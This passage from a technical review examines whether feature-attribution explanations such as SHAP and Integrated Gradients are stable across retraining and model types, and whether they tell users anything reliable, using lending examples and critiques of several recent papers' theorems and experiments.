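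Another option is to use only models for which the conflict cannot arise. If the accepted inputs form a closed convex set, each person has a unique nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with her own input. The change needed to reach it is then an explanation that is both stable, with K at most 1, and recourse-sensitive. For a rule that accepts everybody with x ≥ 1, this change is 1 − x for those below the threshold and 0 for the rest. Linear classifiers meet the convexity condition, but adding a single squared feature can break it, and most neural networks and decision trees are unlikely to meet it.

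The explanation could instead use a more abstract feature that makes the model simple to describe. If z = |x| is the photo's contrast, the site accepts the photo when z ≥ 1, and "increase the contrast" is stable advice that is right for every rejected photo. The user still has to work out how to follow it, and at x = 0 she must choose between lightening and darkening the background. For a large neural network, somebody would also have to find abstract features that people understand and that make the model simple to describe.

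Finally, an explanation could return a set of options instead of a single vector. At x = 0, the set would be {+1, −1}, leaving the choice to the user. Fokkema and colleagues present this as a preliminary idea. If the set includes only changes the user can make, it is {+0.9, −1.1} at x = 0.1, but the second option disappears as soon as x is any larger. Always listing both options removes this jump, but then the user cannot follow some of the advice. The set limited to changes the user can make is also continuous under a weaker definition, which lets options disappear suddenly but not appear suddenly.

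With many features there may be infinitely many acceptable changes, so someone has to decide which to show. If a lender must send the applicant a few principal reasons, shortening the list would make the explanation unstable again, because a small change in her file could alter which options remain.

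## Whether an explanation survives retraining the model

The reasons a lender gives an applicant can also change when the lender retrains its model, even if her file stays the same. Lenders retrain when new data arrive, and many training procedures use random draws, so a second run on the same data can produce a different model. Her explanation may change even if the new model predicts as well as the old one.

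### Two equally good models with opposite explanations

The earlier example with two equal columns shows why she might not get it. Suppose half of the past applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), and one training run returns the model f = x₁ while the next returns g = x₂. No test on this data can distinguish the two models. But for an applicant at (1, 1), the interventional rule gives Shapley values of (1/2, 0) for f and (0, 1/2) for g, and both answers are exact and correct.

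The instability therefore comes from training, and the explanations reflect it accurately. An auditor who reports that f relies on the first column is right about the model in use. She would be mistaken only if she treated this as a claim about the data or next year's model.

Some training procedures avoid the problem. Every model of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ fits this data equally well. A ridge penalty adds w² + (1 − w)² to the loss, which is smallest at w = 1/2, so every run returns the same model. The lasso penalty, |w| + |1 − w|, equals 1 for every w between 0 and 1, so which model is returned depends on the software. A decision tree with a single split can use only one column, and if the training algorithm breaks ties at random, it returns f half the time.

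The conditional rule gives both models (1/4, 1/4), but they agree only because the columns are perfectly correlated. Suppose the columns are standardised and normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the applicant is at (1, 1). For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two interventional scores differ by w₁ − w₂ and the two conditional scores by (1 − ρ)(w₁ − w₂). At ρ = 0.95, f gets conditional scores of (0.525, 0.475) and g gets (0.475, 0.525). The scores hardly change between models, but their order still reverses, so a lender who reports only the top feature gains little from using the conditional rule.

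### An impossibility theorem and its premise

Three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), turned this kind of disagreement into a theorem in their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*. Their scores are averages of the size of each feature's SHAP values over many inputs, but the argument works equally well for one applicant. They ask three things of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model, which means that it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
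- It is stable, which means that the same ranking applies to every model that training can return.
- It is a total ranking, which decides every pair of features.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model f scores j above k and another model f′ scores k above j. Faithfulness then requires ranking j above k for f and k above j for f′, but stability requires the same order for both models. A total ranking must order the two features, so it cannot be both faithful and stable.

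The conclusion is nearly contained in the premise, because one ranking cannot match two models that order a pair of features in opposite ways. The third requirement, that the ranking decide every pair, is not needed for the contradiction, since faithfulness to f already puts j above k and faithfulness to f′ puts k above j. The preprint's slogan, "pick two", therefore does not follow from its own definitions, because a ranking that ties j and k is not faithful to either model. Allowing ties resolves the conflict only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never contradicts a model.

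Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show when the premise holds. Suppose that swapping two columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that for every model in the class, the class also contains the model with those two inputs swapped. The swapped model then has the same expected loss, with the two columns' scores exchanged. If the training procedure treats the columns alike and never returns an exact tie, each column scores higher half the time.

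This argument does not use correlation. Two features with equal effects would swap places at random from one training sample to the next even if they were independent, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem. Correlation matters because it makes larger differences in importance hard to detect. In a linear regression on n rows with noise variance σ², the difference between the estimated effects of two standardised features has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). With 1,000 rows, σ = 1 and true effects of 0.55 and 0.45, a model trained on a fresh sample reverses the order about 1.3% of the time when ρ = 0, and 31% of the time when ρ = 0.95.

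### The ratio for boosted trees, and what Lean checked

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the scores of two interchangeable features become in a single model. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones left. The feature at the root of the first tree gets a head start, because it removes most of the signal that it shares with its partner. For T trees, the preprint assumes that

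- a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it,
- any feature in the group can come first, depending on the seed, and
- the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²).

Dividing the two counts gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. But the preprint's own measurements of split counts are far from this:

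| Correlation | Formula | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The assumed split counts add up to T, the number of trees, only for a group of two features and one split per tree. The experiment used groups of five. For 100 trees at ρ = 0.9, the formulas give about 148 splits for one group, but 100 single-split trees can make only 100. Replacing ρ² with αρ², where α is fitted to the data, describes the single-split trees well. For trees of depth 3, the measured ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

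The preprint's claim that the ratio is infinite for the lasso at any positive correlation is also wrong. With equal true effects and a correlation below 1, the expected loss plus the penalty has a unique minimum, and by symmetry both features have the same weight there. More than one split of the weight can minimize this sum only when the features are perfectly correlated.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. They report 305 theorems derived from 16 axioms. Lean confirmed that the impossibility follows from the Rashomon property without any of the axioms, and that the ratio follows from the assumptions about splits. It cannot confirm that real boosted trees satisfy those assumptions. It also did not flag the unnecessary third requirement, because a proof with an extra premise is still valid. Through this work, they found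 two logical inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms. They then constructed a small artificial example that satisfies all the axioms about models, which shows that these axioms no longer contradict one another.

### How often the order changes in practice

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets, using XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. They examined pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and called a data set unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair. By this definition, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

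A single unstable pair is enough for a data set to count, even if the pair is at the bottom of the ranking, and data sets with more features have more pairs. The survey therefore does not support the preprint's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of the data sets. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because testing only 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but it can also flag a stable pair by chance. If 5% of all possible models would reverse a pair, the pair still has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and among ten independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 54%.

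They also simulated lending decisions, training 25 models on data with five correlated income columns and three other columns. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were turned down, the top reason depended on which model the lender used. But in real data from Lending Club, an online lender, none of the three correlated pairs of columns was unstable. For example, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so it ranked higher in every model. A lender therefore cannot tell from correlations alone whether the reasons it gives will stay the same after retraining.

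Fixing the seed doesn't keep feature rankings stable when the training data changes. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost produced the same ranking with all 50 seeds on a breast cancer data set. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when only XGBoost's internal sampling varied.

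Neural networks varied more, with 380 of 435 feature pairs unstable across 20 networks trained on the same cancer data. Sampling error in the Shapley values accounts for little of this, since explaining a single network 20 times with different background rows made only 47 pairs unstable.

A small experiment on the language model DistilBERT measured importance by attention, the model's internal weighting of the words in a text. After the model was fine-tuned five separate times, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs counted as unstable. With five models, a pair counts as unstable even if only one model's result differs from the rest, and Caraker and colleagues describe the finding as suggestive only.

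### Averaging the scores of many models

The preprint's remedy is to train many models and average their scores. In the example with two equal columns, the average of (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) is (1/4, 1/4). If the models are independent, the standard deviation of the average is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of models.

Shapley values are linear in the model, so this average is the exact explanation of the averaged model, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Caraker and colleagues, however, recommend keeping a single model for predictions and averaging only the explanations. If the lender uses f, the adverse action notice would then attribute part of the decision to a column that f doesn't use. A lender that wants to give averaged explanations should also make its decisions with the averaged model.

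The preprint recommends at least 25 models and says that this brings the share of reversals below 1%. That was true of its synthetic data, but not of the hardest pair in the cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei. The order of that pair reversed 45% of the time with one model, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 means nothing, because there were only 50 models to draw from and every such average was the same. For a 5% chance of the wrong order, Caraker and colleagues derive the requirement

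M ≥ 2.71·s²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the two scores and s is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For the cancer pair, this comes to about 120 models.

When two features are truly equal, no number of models is enough to settle their order. The preprint proves that they tie exactly in a balanced set of models, in which each feature comes first equally often. A set of 25 models cannot be balanced between two features because 25 is odd. In practice, one average will be slightly higher, and the seeds determine which one.

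Caraker and colleagues therefore add a test, and report a tie when the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They put the chance that a retrained model reverses a difference that passes at no more than about 2.5%, but their own formula gives a much higher figure. With 25 models, an average difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors is only 0.39 standard deviations across models, so about 35% of single models would reverse the order. The test shows which feature scores higher on average, which is much weaker than showing that the next model will rank the features the same way.

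### Disagreement between kinds of model

A lender may also replace boosted trees with a logistic regression of similar accuracy. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the explanations of four tree ensembles and one logistic regression on 24 data sets. The comparison used only the test cases to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total. It measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations rank the features identically and −1 if the rankings are reversed.

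In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. One example uses data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. For defendants whom both XGBoost and the logistic regression called high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for the logistic regression.

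Two models can give a defendant the same label even if one puts the risk at 51% and the other at 99%. The study also computed the trees' scores with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression's with KernelSHAP. The two methods usually use different value functions, so some of the gap may come from the explanation method.

To isolate the effect of model type, Thackshanaramana fixed the training data and changed only the seed. The explanations of two XGBoost models then had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 data sets, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But such perfect agreement suggests that the seed changed nothing, as in Caraker and colleagues' runs without random sampling, and that the experiment compared each XGBoost model with a copy of itself. Neural networks, whose random starting weights depend on the seed, averaged only 0.55 among themselves, hardly more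 than the 0.51 between neural networks and trees.

The paper also offers a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models never closes, however much data there is. It depends on a lemma that the Shapley values of two tree models converge when their predictions do:

1. As the data grow, two models that agree on all of it will also agree on almost every new input.
2. The value functions v(S) of the two models therefore converge for every set S.
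3. The Shapley values are weighted sums of differences between these values, so they converge too.
4. The rank correlation between the two explanations therefore approaches 1.

Step 2 fails under the interventional rule, which runs the models on inputs that may never occur. For example, when the two columns are equal and contain only zeros and ones, a tree with a single split can represent either the model x₁ or the model x₂. The two trees agree on every applicant, however many there are, but the interventional rule still gives attributions of (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), whose rank correlation is −1. If the columns differ for 1% of applicants, the trees still agree on the other 99%, and their attributions can still rank the two features in opposite orders.

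Step 2 holds under the conditional rule, but step 4 can still fail because a small change in nearly tied scores can reverse their ranks. For example, the scores (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) are almost identical, but their rank correlation is −1. The lemma would also need to assume that the limiting scores have no ties and that the data cover the feature combinations on which the value function runs the models.

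A deeper problem with the theorem is that none of the four steps uses the fact that both models are trees. If the argument were valid, it would also show that explanations converge for a tree and a linear model that agree on all the data, which is the opposite of what the theorem claims. The measurements show that explanations often differ between accurate models of different kinds, but the paper does not prove that they must always differ.

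### Reporting only what all good models agree on

A lender could leave disagreements between models unresolved instead of averaging them away. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) count every model whose loss stays within a fixed tolerance as good, and report only statements on which all good models agree. A feature appears only if its score has the same sign in all of them, and one feature ranks above another only if it does so in all of them. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs of features unranked.

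Their first example has four features and a target that treats x₁ and x₂ symmetrically. They trained five neural networks, all with small errors. At a point where x₁ = x₂, the networks' average scores were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, a difference that does not come from the target. Four networks ranked x₂ first, but the second most accurate network ranked x₁ first. The partial order places both features above x₃ but does not rank them against each other. It omits x₄, which has no effect on the target, because the sign of its score differs between networks.

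Requiring unanimity also prevents cycles, which majority voting allows. If three models rank features as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two of the three rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a. Laberge and colleagues also prove that every ordering they report holds in the averaged ranking of any set of good models, so their method only removes claims from that ranking.

For linear regression, nobody has to train the good models one by one. Their weights fill an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights, and any weighted sum of scores ranges over

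best value ± √(e · aᵀA⁻¹a).

Here e is the permitted increase in mean squared error, A is the matrix of average products of the features, and a holds the numbers by which the sum multiplies the weights. Take two standardised features and an applicant at (1, 1), for whom the best model gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. With e = 0.01, the good models allow these ranges:

| Quantity | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.95 |
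|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| Second score | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| First minus second | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.43 to 0.83 |
| Sum of both | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the good models differ on which feature matters more, but both features raise the prediction in all of them, and the features' combined score is as certain as before. The lender could therefore report the two as a single reason. If the columns are exactly equal, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, not their signs, because 6x₁ − 5x₂ fits as well as x₁.

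Laberge and colleagues also provide methods for kernel ridge regression, a smooth non-linear model, and for random forests. For forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that uses at least m of them. A feature's lowest possible score is the average of its m lowest scores among the trees, so they do not have to list the forests. They choose m so that every such forest meets the tolerance. This leaves out some forests that also meet the tolerance and might have disagreed. For neural networks, they can compare only the ones they have trained, so even if five agree, a sixth could disagree.

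The user must choose the tolerance as well. A larger one admits more models and leaves fewer statements, until nothing remains to report.

A consensus across models can also omit a feature that one particular model uses. Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a 54-year-old white defendant who had a longer record but a lower score. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. In other models, with a loss at most 2% above the minimum, its contribution was negative, so the partial order omits race and puts age at the top. This is a sensible answer to whether the data require race as an explanation, but Laberge and colleagues warn against reading it as a fact about COMPAS itself. If a court or a lender were using the best-fitting model, an auditor checking for the influence of race would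 need that model's own attributions, because the consensus omits race.

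## What a user may conclude about the model from an attribution

A feature's negative attribution, even when computed exactly, does not mean that increasing the feature would lower the model's output. Suppose a lender's model predicts risk as f = x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's debt. If her debt is 0.2 and the average is 0.5, her debt gets a score of −0.3. The score is negative only because she has less debt than average, and more debt would raise her predicted risk.

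In a linear model, she can correct for this by dividing the score by the difference between her debt and the baseline's. Here −0.3/−0.3 = 1, which is the model's slope. In a curved model, the same division gives at best an average slope between the baseline and her position, and the slope at her position may have the opposite sign. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for rich classes of models, no way of reading the scores is sure to do better than guessing.

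### The question as a hypothesis test

They treat the applicant's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near her input x. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with debt when debt is within δ of its current value, and the alternative that the output falls over the same range. She sees only the attribution, and she can interpret it with any function h that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

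Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which her rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst model. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom of Integrated Gradients.)

A perfect rule has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has sensitivity τ and specificity 1 − τ, which add up to 1. By the theorem, if the attribution method is complete and "linear", no rule can have a sum above 1.

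"Linear" here is a requirement only for additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where the score of feature j must be the score that fⱼ would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the interventional rule are both complete and linear in this sense. The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional rule to future work.

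The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline is the training data, a single row outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes those that behave in either of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so they satisfy the second assumption when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

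### Two models with one attribution

The proof constructs models that use a single feature. Suppose that feature is debt, the applicant's debt is 1, the baseline is 0, and she wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. The following two models consist of straight lines between the listed points:

| Debt | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
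| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both models ignore the other features, which therefore get a score of 0. By completeness, debt gets f(1) − f(0), which is also 0 for both models. If her rule rejects with probability p when all scores are 0, its specificity is at most 1 − p because of the rising model and its sensitivity is at most p because of the falling one, so the two sum to at most 1.

We could give debt any other score by changing f(0). With f(0) = 0.2, debt scores 0.3 in both models, and they behave as before between 0.8 and 1.2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, every possible score is compatible with every possible behaviour near x. This result is stronger than the earlier theorem on recourse because the failure can occur at any input, not just at some inputs.

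The baseline has to lie partly outside the neighbourhood because the proof adjusts the model only outside the neighbourhood. In these one-feature models, the applicant can correctly conclude from the score that her risk would be exactly the same if she moved all the way to the baseline.

### A simple family in which the sign misleads

A lender might object that training would never produce such bent models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a family too simple for the theorem to apply, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They ask how often the attribution at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope there.

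One example has n = 2 and a symmetric baseline with E[X²] = 0.75, such as one with half its weight at 0.87 and half at −0.87.

1. The output at x = 1 is a − 1, and the average output over the baseline is 0.75a, because E[X] = 0.
2. By completeness, the attribution is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1. It is positive when a > 4.
3. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 1/2.
4. The signs disagree when a lies between 1/2 and 4, which has a probability of about 0.31.

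With a = 1, for example, the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is 1.

According to the proposition, the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of models for every n ≥ 2, provided that E[Xⁿ] is between 1/2 and 1. But the proof leaves out the term E[X], so the result holds only for baselines with mean 0. For example, if the baseline is the single point 0.87, E[X²] is about 0.75, which meets the condition, but the signs disagree for only about 1% of models.

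In the symmetric case, the attribution φ also contains more information than its sign. A user who knows the family and the baseline can solve for a and recover the slope exactly as 8φ + 7. In this family, the user goes wrong by reading only the sign, whereas in the theorem's rich classes no formula could recover the slope from the attribution.

### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with real networks on eight standard data sets: five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three collections of small images. They trained ten neural networks with different seeds on each data set and explained 20 random test examples per network.

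They found the right answers by running the network. For each example and feature, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. There were two tasks:

- Recourse: does the output tend to be higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down? The rule answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable cases? The rule answers yes if the size of the score exceeds a threshold.

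SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all data sets and tasks, across 40 thresholds. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did much better than guessing on the image data. Integrated Gradients was generally worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum.

The rule is probably partly responsible for the poor recourse results. Every feature in the rescaled tables had mean 0. For a linear model with weight w, both SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then give the score w·x, which has the sign of w only if the feature is above average. A symmetrically distributed feature is above average half the time, so the rule would do no better than chance even on a linear model. With the minimum as baseline, x minus the baseline is never negative, so the sign is right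 for a linear model, which may be why that baseline did better.

The image results are also hard to interpret because the task concerned ten single pixels per example, while the SHAP software masked pixels in groups. The experiments are good evidence against treating the sign of a score as a direction for change, but they do not test more careful readings, such as dividing the score by the distance from the baseline.

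### Running the model instead

Finding the right answers in the experiments took 20 runs of the network per feature. Computing the SHAP scores for one row of a table took up to 50,000 runs, because it combined 500 sets of features with 100 background rows. So an applicant who wants to know how having less debt would change her predicted risk is better served if the lender changes the debt in her file and reruns the model.

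Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach when the output has a known Lipschitz constant L. The task is to tell models that ignore a feature over a range of length δ from models whose output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. With n random queries, the specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. Three evenly spaced queries would give certainty, because every point in the range would be within 0.0084 of a query, and a change of 0.01 could not vanish over that distance. Knowing L does not help someone who has only the SHAP scores, because the impossibility theorem also holds for models with a limited slope.

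The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, one estimate is that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

A user can also answer a sufficiently local question from the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for some small δ, the gradient perfectly separates models whose output moves by more than εδ within the neighbourhood from models whose output moves by at most half as much. They claim that one δ works for the whole class, but they prove only that each model has a suitable δ. No single δ works for a rich class, because for any δ, some model has gradient 0 at x but rises steeply just inside the edge of the neighbourhood. The result does hold if the models' gradients have Lipschitz constant β and δ is at most ε/(2β).

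### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result. One pair of models with the same attribution is enough to prove it, whether or not training would ever produce either model. If a lender already knows, for instance, that her model's predicted risk never falls as debt rises, she can rule out the model in which it falls and doesn't need the attribution to learn the direction.

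The theorem also concerns local questions. It doesn't rule out using an attribution to decide how much of the difference between an applicant and the baseline to credit to debt, because that amount is the attribution itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2021 paper in which Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values to analyse eligibility criteria for cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured benefit. The theorem does not strictly apply, because a criterion is either on or off and has no neighbourhood, but the inference is still unsafe. A criterion that raises the result by 0.1 when a second criterion is absent and lowers it by 0.1 when the second is present has a Shapley value of exactly 0.

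### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

The quadratic family and the rich classes differ in what the user knows before she sees the attribution. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues, makes this prior knowledge part of the definition. It starts from three sets:

- F contains all the models that the user considers possible.
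- F_predict contains those that make the observed prediction at x₀.
- F_explain contains those that make the observed prediction and also have the observed explanation at x₀.

An explanation is informative if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its models can fit random noise:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

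Here x₁, …, xₙ are random inputs, and each σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can fit any labels, the complexity is 1. If the class contains only one model, the complexity is 0, because a fixed model matches random signs no better than chance.

For example, suppose the user knows the prediction at x₀ = 1/2, and also knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1 and that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a random input x, the line can be up to |x − 1/2| above or below the known prediction, so with n = 1 the complexity of F_predict is the average of |x − 1/2|, which is 1/4. The gradient then gives the slope, which leaves only one possible line and reduces the complexity to 0.

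An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree has a gradient of 0 everywhere except on the boundaries between its leaves, so a gradient of 0 at x₀ rules out the trees with a boundary exactly there. The remaining trees can fit random labels just as well, so this explanation is uninformative.

### Why gradients and SHAP can fail to inform

As with the polynomials discussed earlier, gradients are not informative if F contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. We can take a function that best fits the n random labels and bend it in a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of the n inputs. The bend gives the function the observed gradient without changing how well it fits the labels.

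A limit on the slope does not prevent this, because a small enough bend needs only moderate slopes. Günther and colleagues therefore add the limit β on how fast the gradient can change. Any bend must then reach far enough from x₀ to affect other inputs, which makes gradients informative.

They leave open how small β must be for an explanation to be useful. For Integrated Gradients, one answer is small enough to determine the sign of a feature's slope at the input. The average gradient between the baseline and the input differs from the gradient at the input by at most βR/2, where R is the distance between the two points. The slope for feature i is then within βR/2 of φᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so its sign is certain only if that ratio is larger than βR/2 in absolute value. For the toy risk score x₁·x₂², β is about 3.24 and R is √2, so the margin is 2.29. The ratio for missed payments is only 2/3, so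 the applicant could not deduce from the attribution and β that the slope is positive.

SHAP scores depend on much more of the model than a gradient does, but they are still not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. With the interventional rule, the scores depend on the average output and on the outputs at all inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can fit the n random labels with tiny leaves that avoid all those inputs, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average unchanged, so the SHAP scores stay the same.

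The result also holds for additive models built from deep one-feature trees, even though SHAP recovers the components of such a model exactly, giving feature j the value gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. The applicant learns exactly what her own debt contributes, but nothing about what a slightly different debt would contribute.

A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. If fitting the labels uses all of them, none are left to restore the average, so SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth once n is large enough. It is also informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid, if the data can fall into every cell. When two columns are always equal, the data fall only on the diagonal. The model's values on the off-diagonal cells can then be chosen to produce any SHAP scores, and the scores are no longer informative for models with a known average of 0.

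### Explanations attested over a neighbourhood

The lender can report how the explanation behaves near x₀ instead of restricting the class of models. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it meets the Lipschitz condition with constant δ within a radius r of x₀. The lender reports r and δ along with the scores. Locally stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with a limited slope, although plain gradients are not.

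Suppose the lender reports a gradient of 2 for debt, with r = 0.1 and δ = 5. If the applicant lowers her debt by 0.1 and changes nothing else, the slope along the way differs from 2 by at most 0.5, and she can plan on her predicted risk falling by between 0.175 and 0.225.

The theorem covers gradients, but a similar guarantee would also be useful for complete methods. If two nearby inputs have nearly the same scores, the sums of their scores are nearly the same, and by completeness so are their predictions. With 20 features, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a change of length up to 0.1 would move the prediction by at most √20 · 0.1 · 0.1, or about 0.045.

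*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) takes up the same idea, that explanations tend to be informative where one can find a local region in which they vary little.

Somebody still has to check the lender's statement. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors or groups of users who collect decisions and explanations from a provider they do not trust and test whether the two are consistent. It gives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Without further knowledge of the model, no finite number of queries can confirm r and δ, because the model could have a steep ripple between the queried points. The lender would need an argument from the model's structure, such as a limit on its curvature derived from its weights.

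Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer can assure users that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

### Whether this measure captures what users want

Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their proofs for shallow trees and known grids use only the fact that, by SHAP's completeness, a user can work out the model's average output from the scores and the prediction. An "explanation" that reported only this average would therefore be informative by the same proofs, but an applicant would learn nothing about her debt from it.

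It is less clear whether a statement must be informative in the technical sense to be useful. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that the model would have accepted her with a debt of 0.4 and everything else unchanged. This is very useful if she can reduce her debt to exactly 0.4 and the lender keeps its model. But for deep trees or continuous functions, the statement is not technically informative, because it concerns a single point, which random inputs almost never hit. The applicant may also end up at 0.39, about which she has learned nothing. That is a good reason to prefer statements about regions, but the statement about 0.4 still has some value.

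The measure also seems too strict about statements that are nearly always true. An anchor is a rule, such as "debt below 0.3 and no missed payments", stated with the share of people satisfying it who get the same decision. An anchor with a share of 100% is informative for trees of any depth. Most users would also find a 99% rule helpful, but it doesn't count as informative when trees can have any depth, because a deep tree can put the n random inputs into tiny leaves that together make up exactly 1% of the region.

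Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the user's decision instead. They value an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve performance on a specified task. One of their measures is the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation.

Suppose a user has a model from the quadratic family described earlier and must decide whether to raise or lower x from 1 to increase the output slightly. Without an explanation, her best choice is always to lower it, which is right for 69% of models. If she follows the sign of the attribution, she is still right 69% of the time, because the sign is negative for practically every model. If she uses the formula 8φ + 7, she is right every time. The attribution therefore improves an ideal user's accuracy by 31 percentage points but doesn't help a user who reads only the sign. Rademacher complexity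 cannot express this difference, because it does not depend on who reads the explanation or why.

### When a feature can safely be discarded

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the data and treat the features with small averages as unimportant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether this is sound. A feature can be discarded if changing it alone never changes the model's output.

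Even an average of exactly 0 is not enough. Their counterexample is a function on a ring-shaped set of data, which they found by linear programming, but three types of applicant are enough to show the problem. Suppose one third of applicants have no missed payments and no mortgage, one third have one missed payment and no mortgage, and one third have two missed payments and a mortgage. The model returns these risk scores:

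| Missed payments | No mortgage | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Take an applicant with no missed payments and no mortgage. The average prediction is 0.5. If only her missed payments are known, the interventional rule averages 0.4 and 1 with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.6. If only the absence of a mortgage is known, it gives 0.5. The Shapley value of missed payments is therefore

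½ · (0.6 − 0.5) + ½ · (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.

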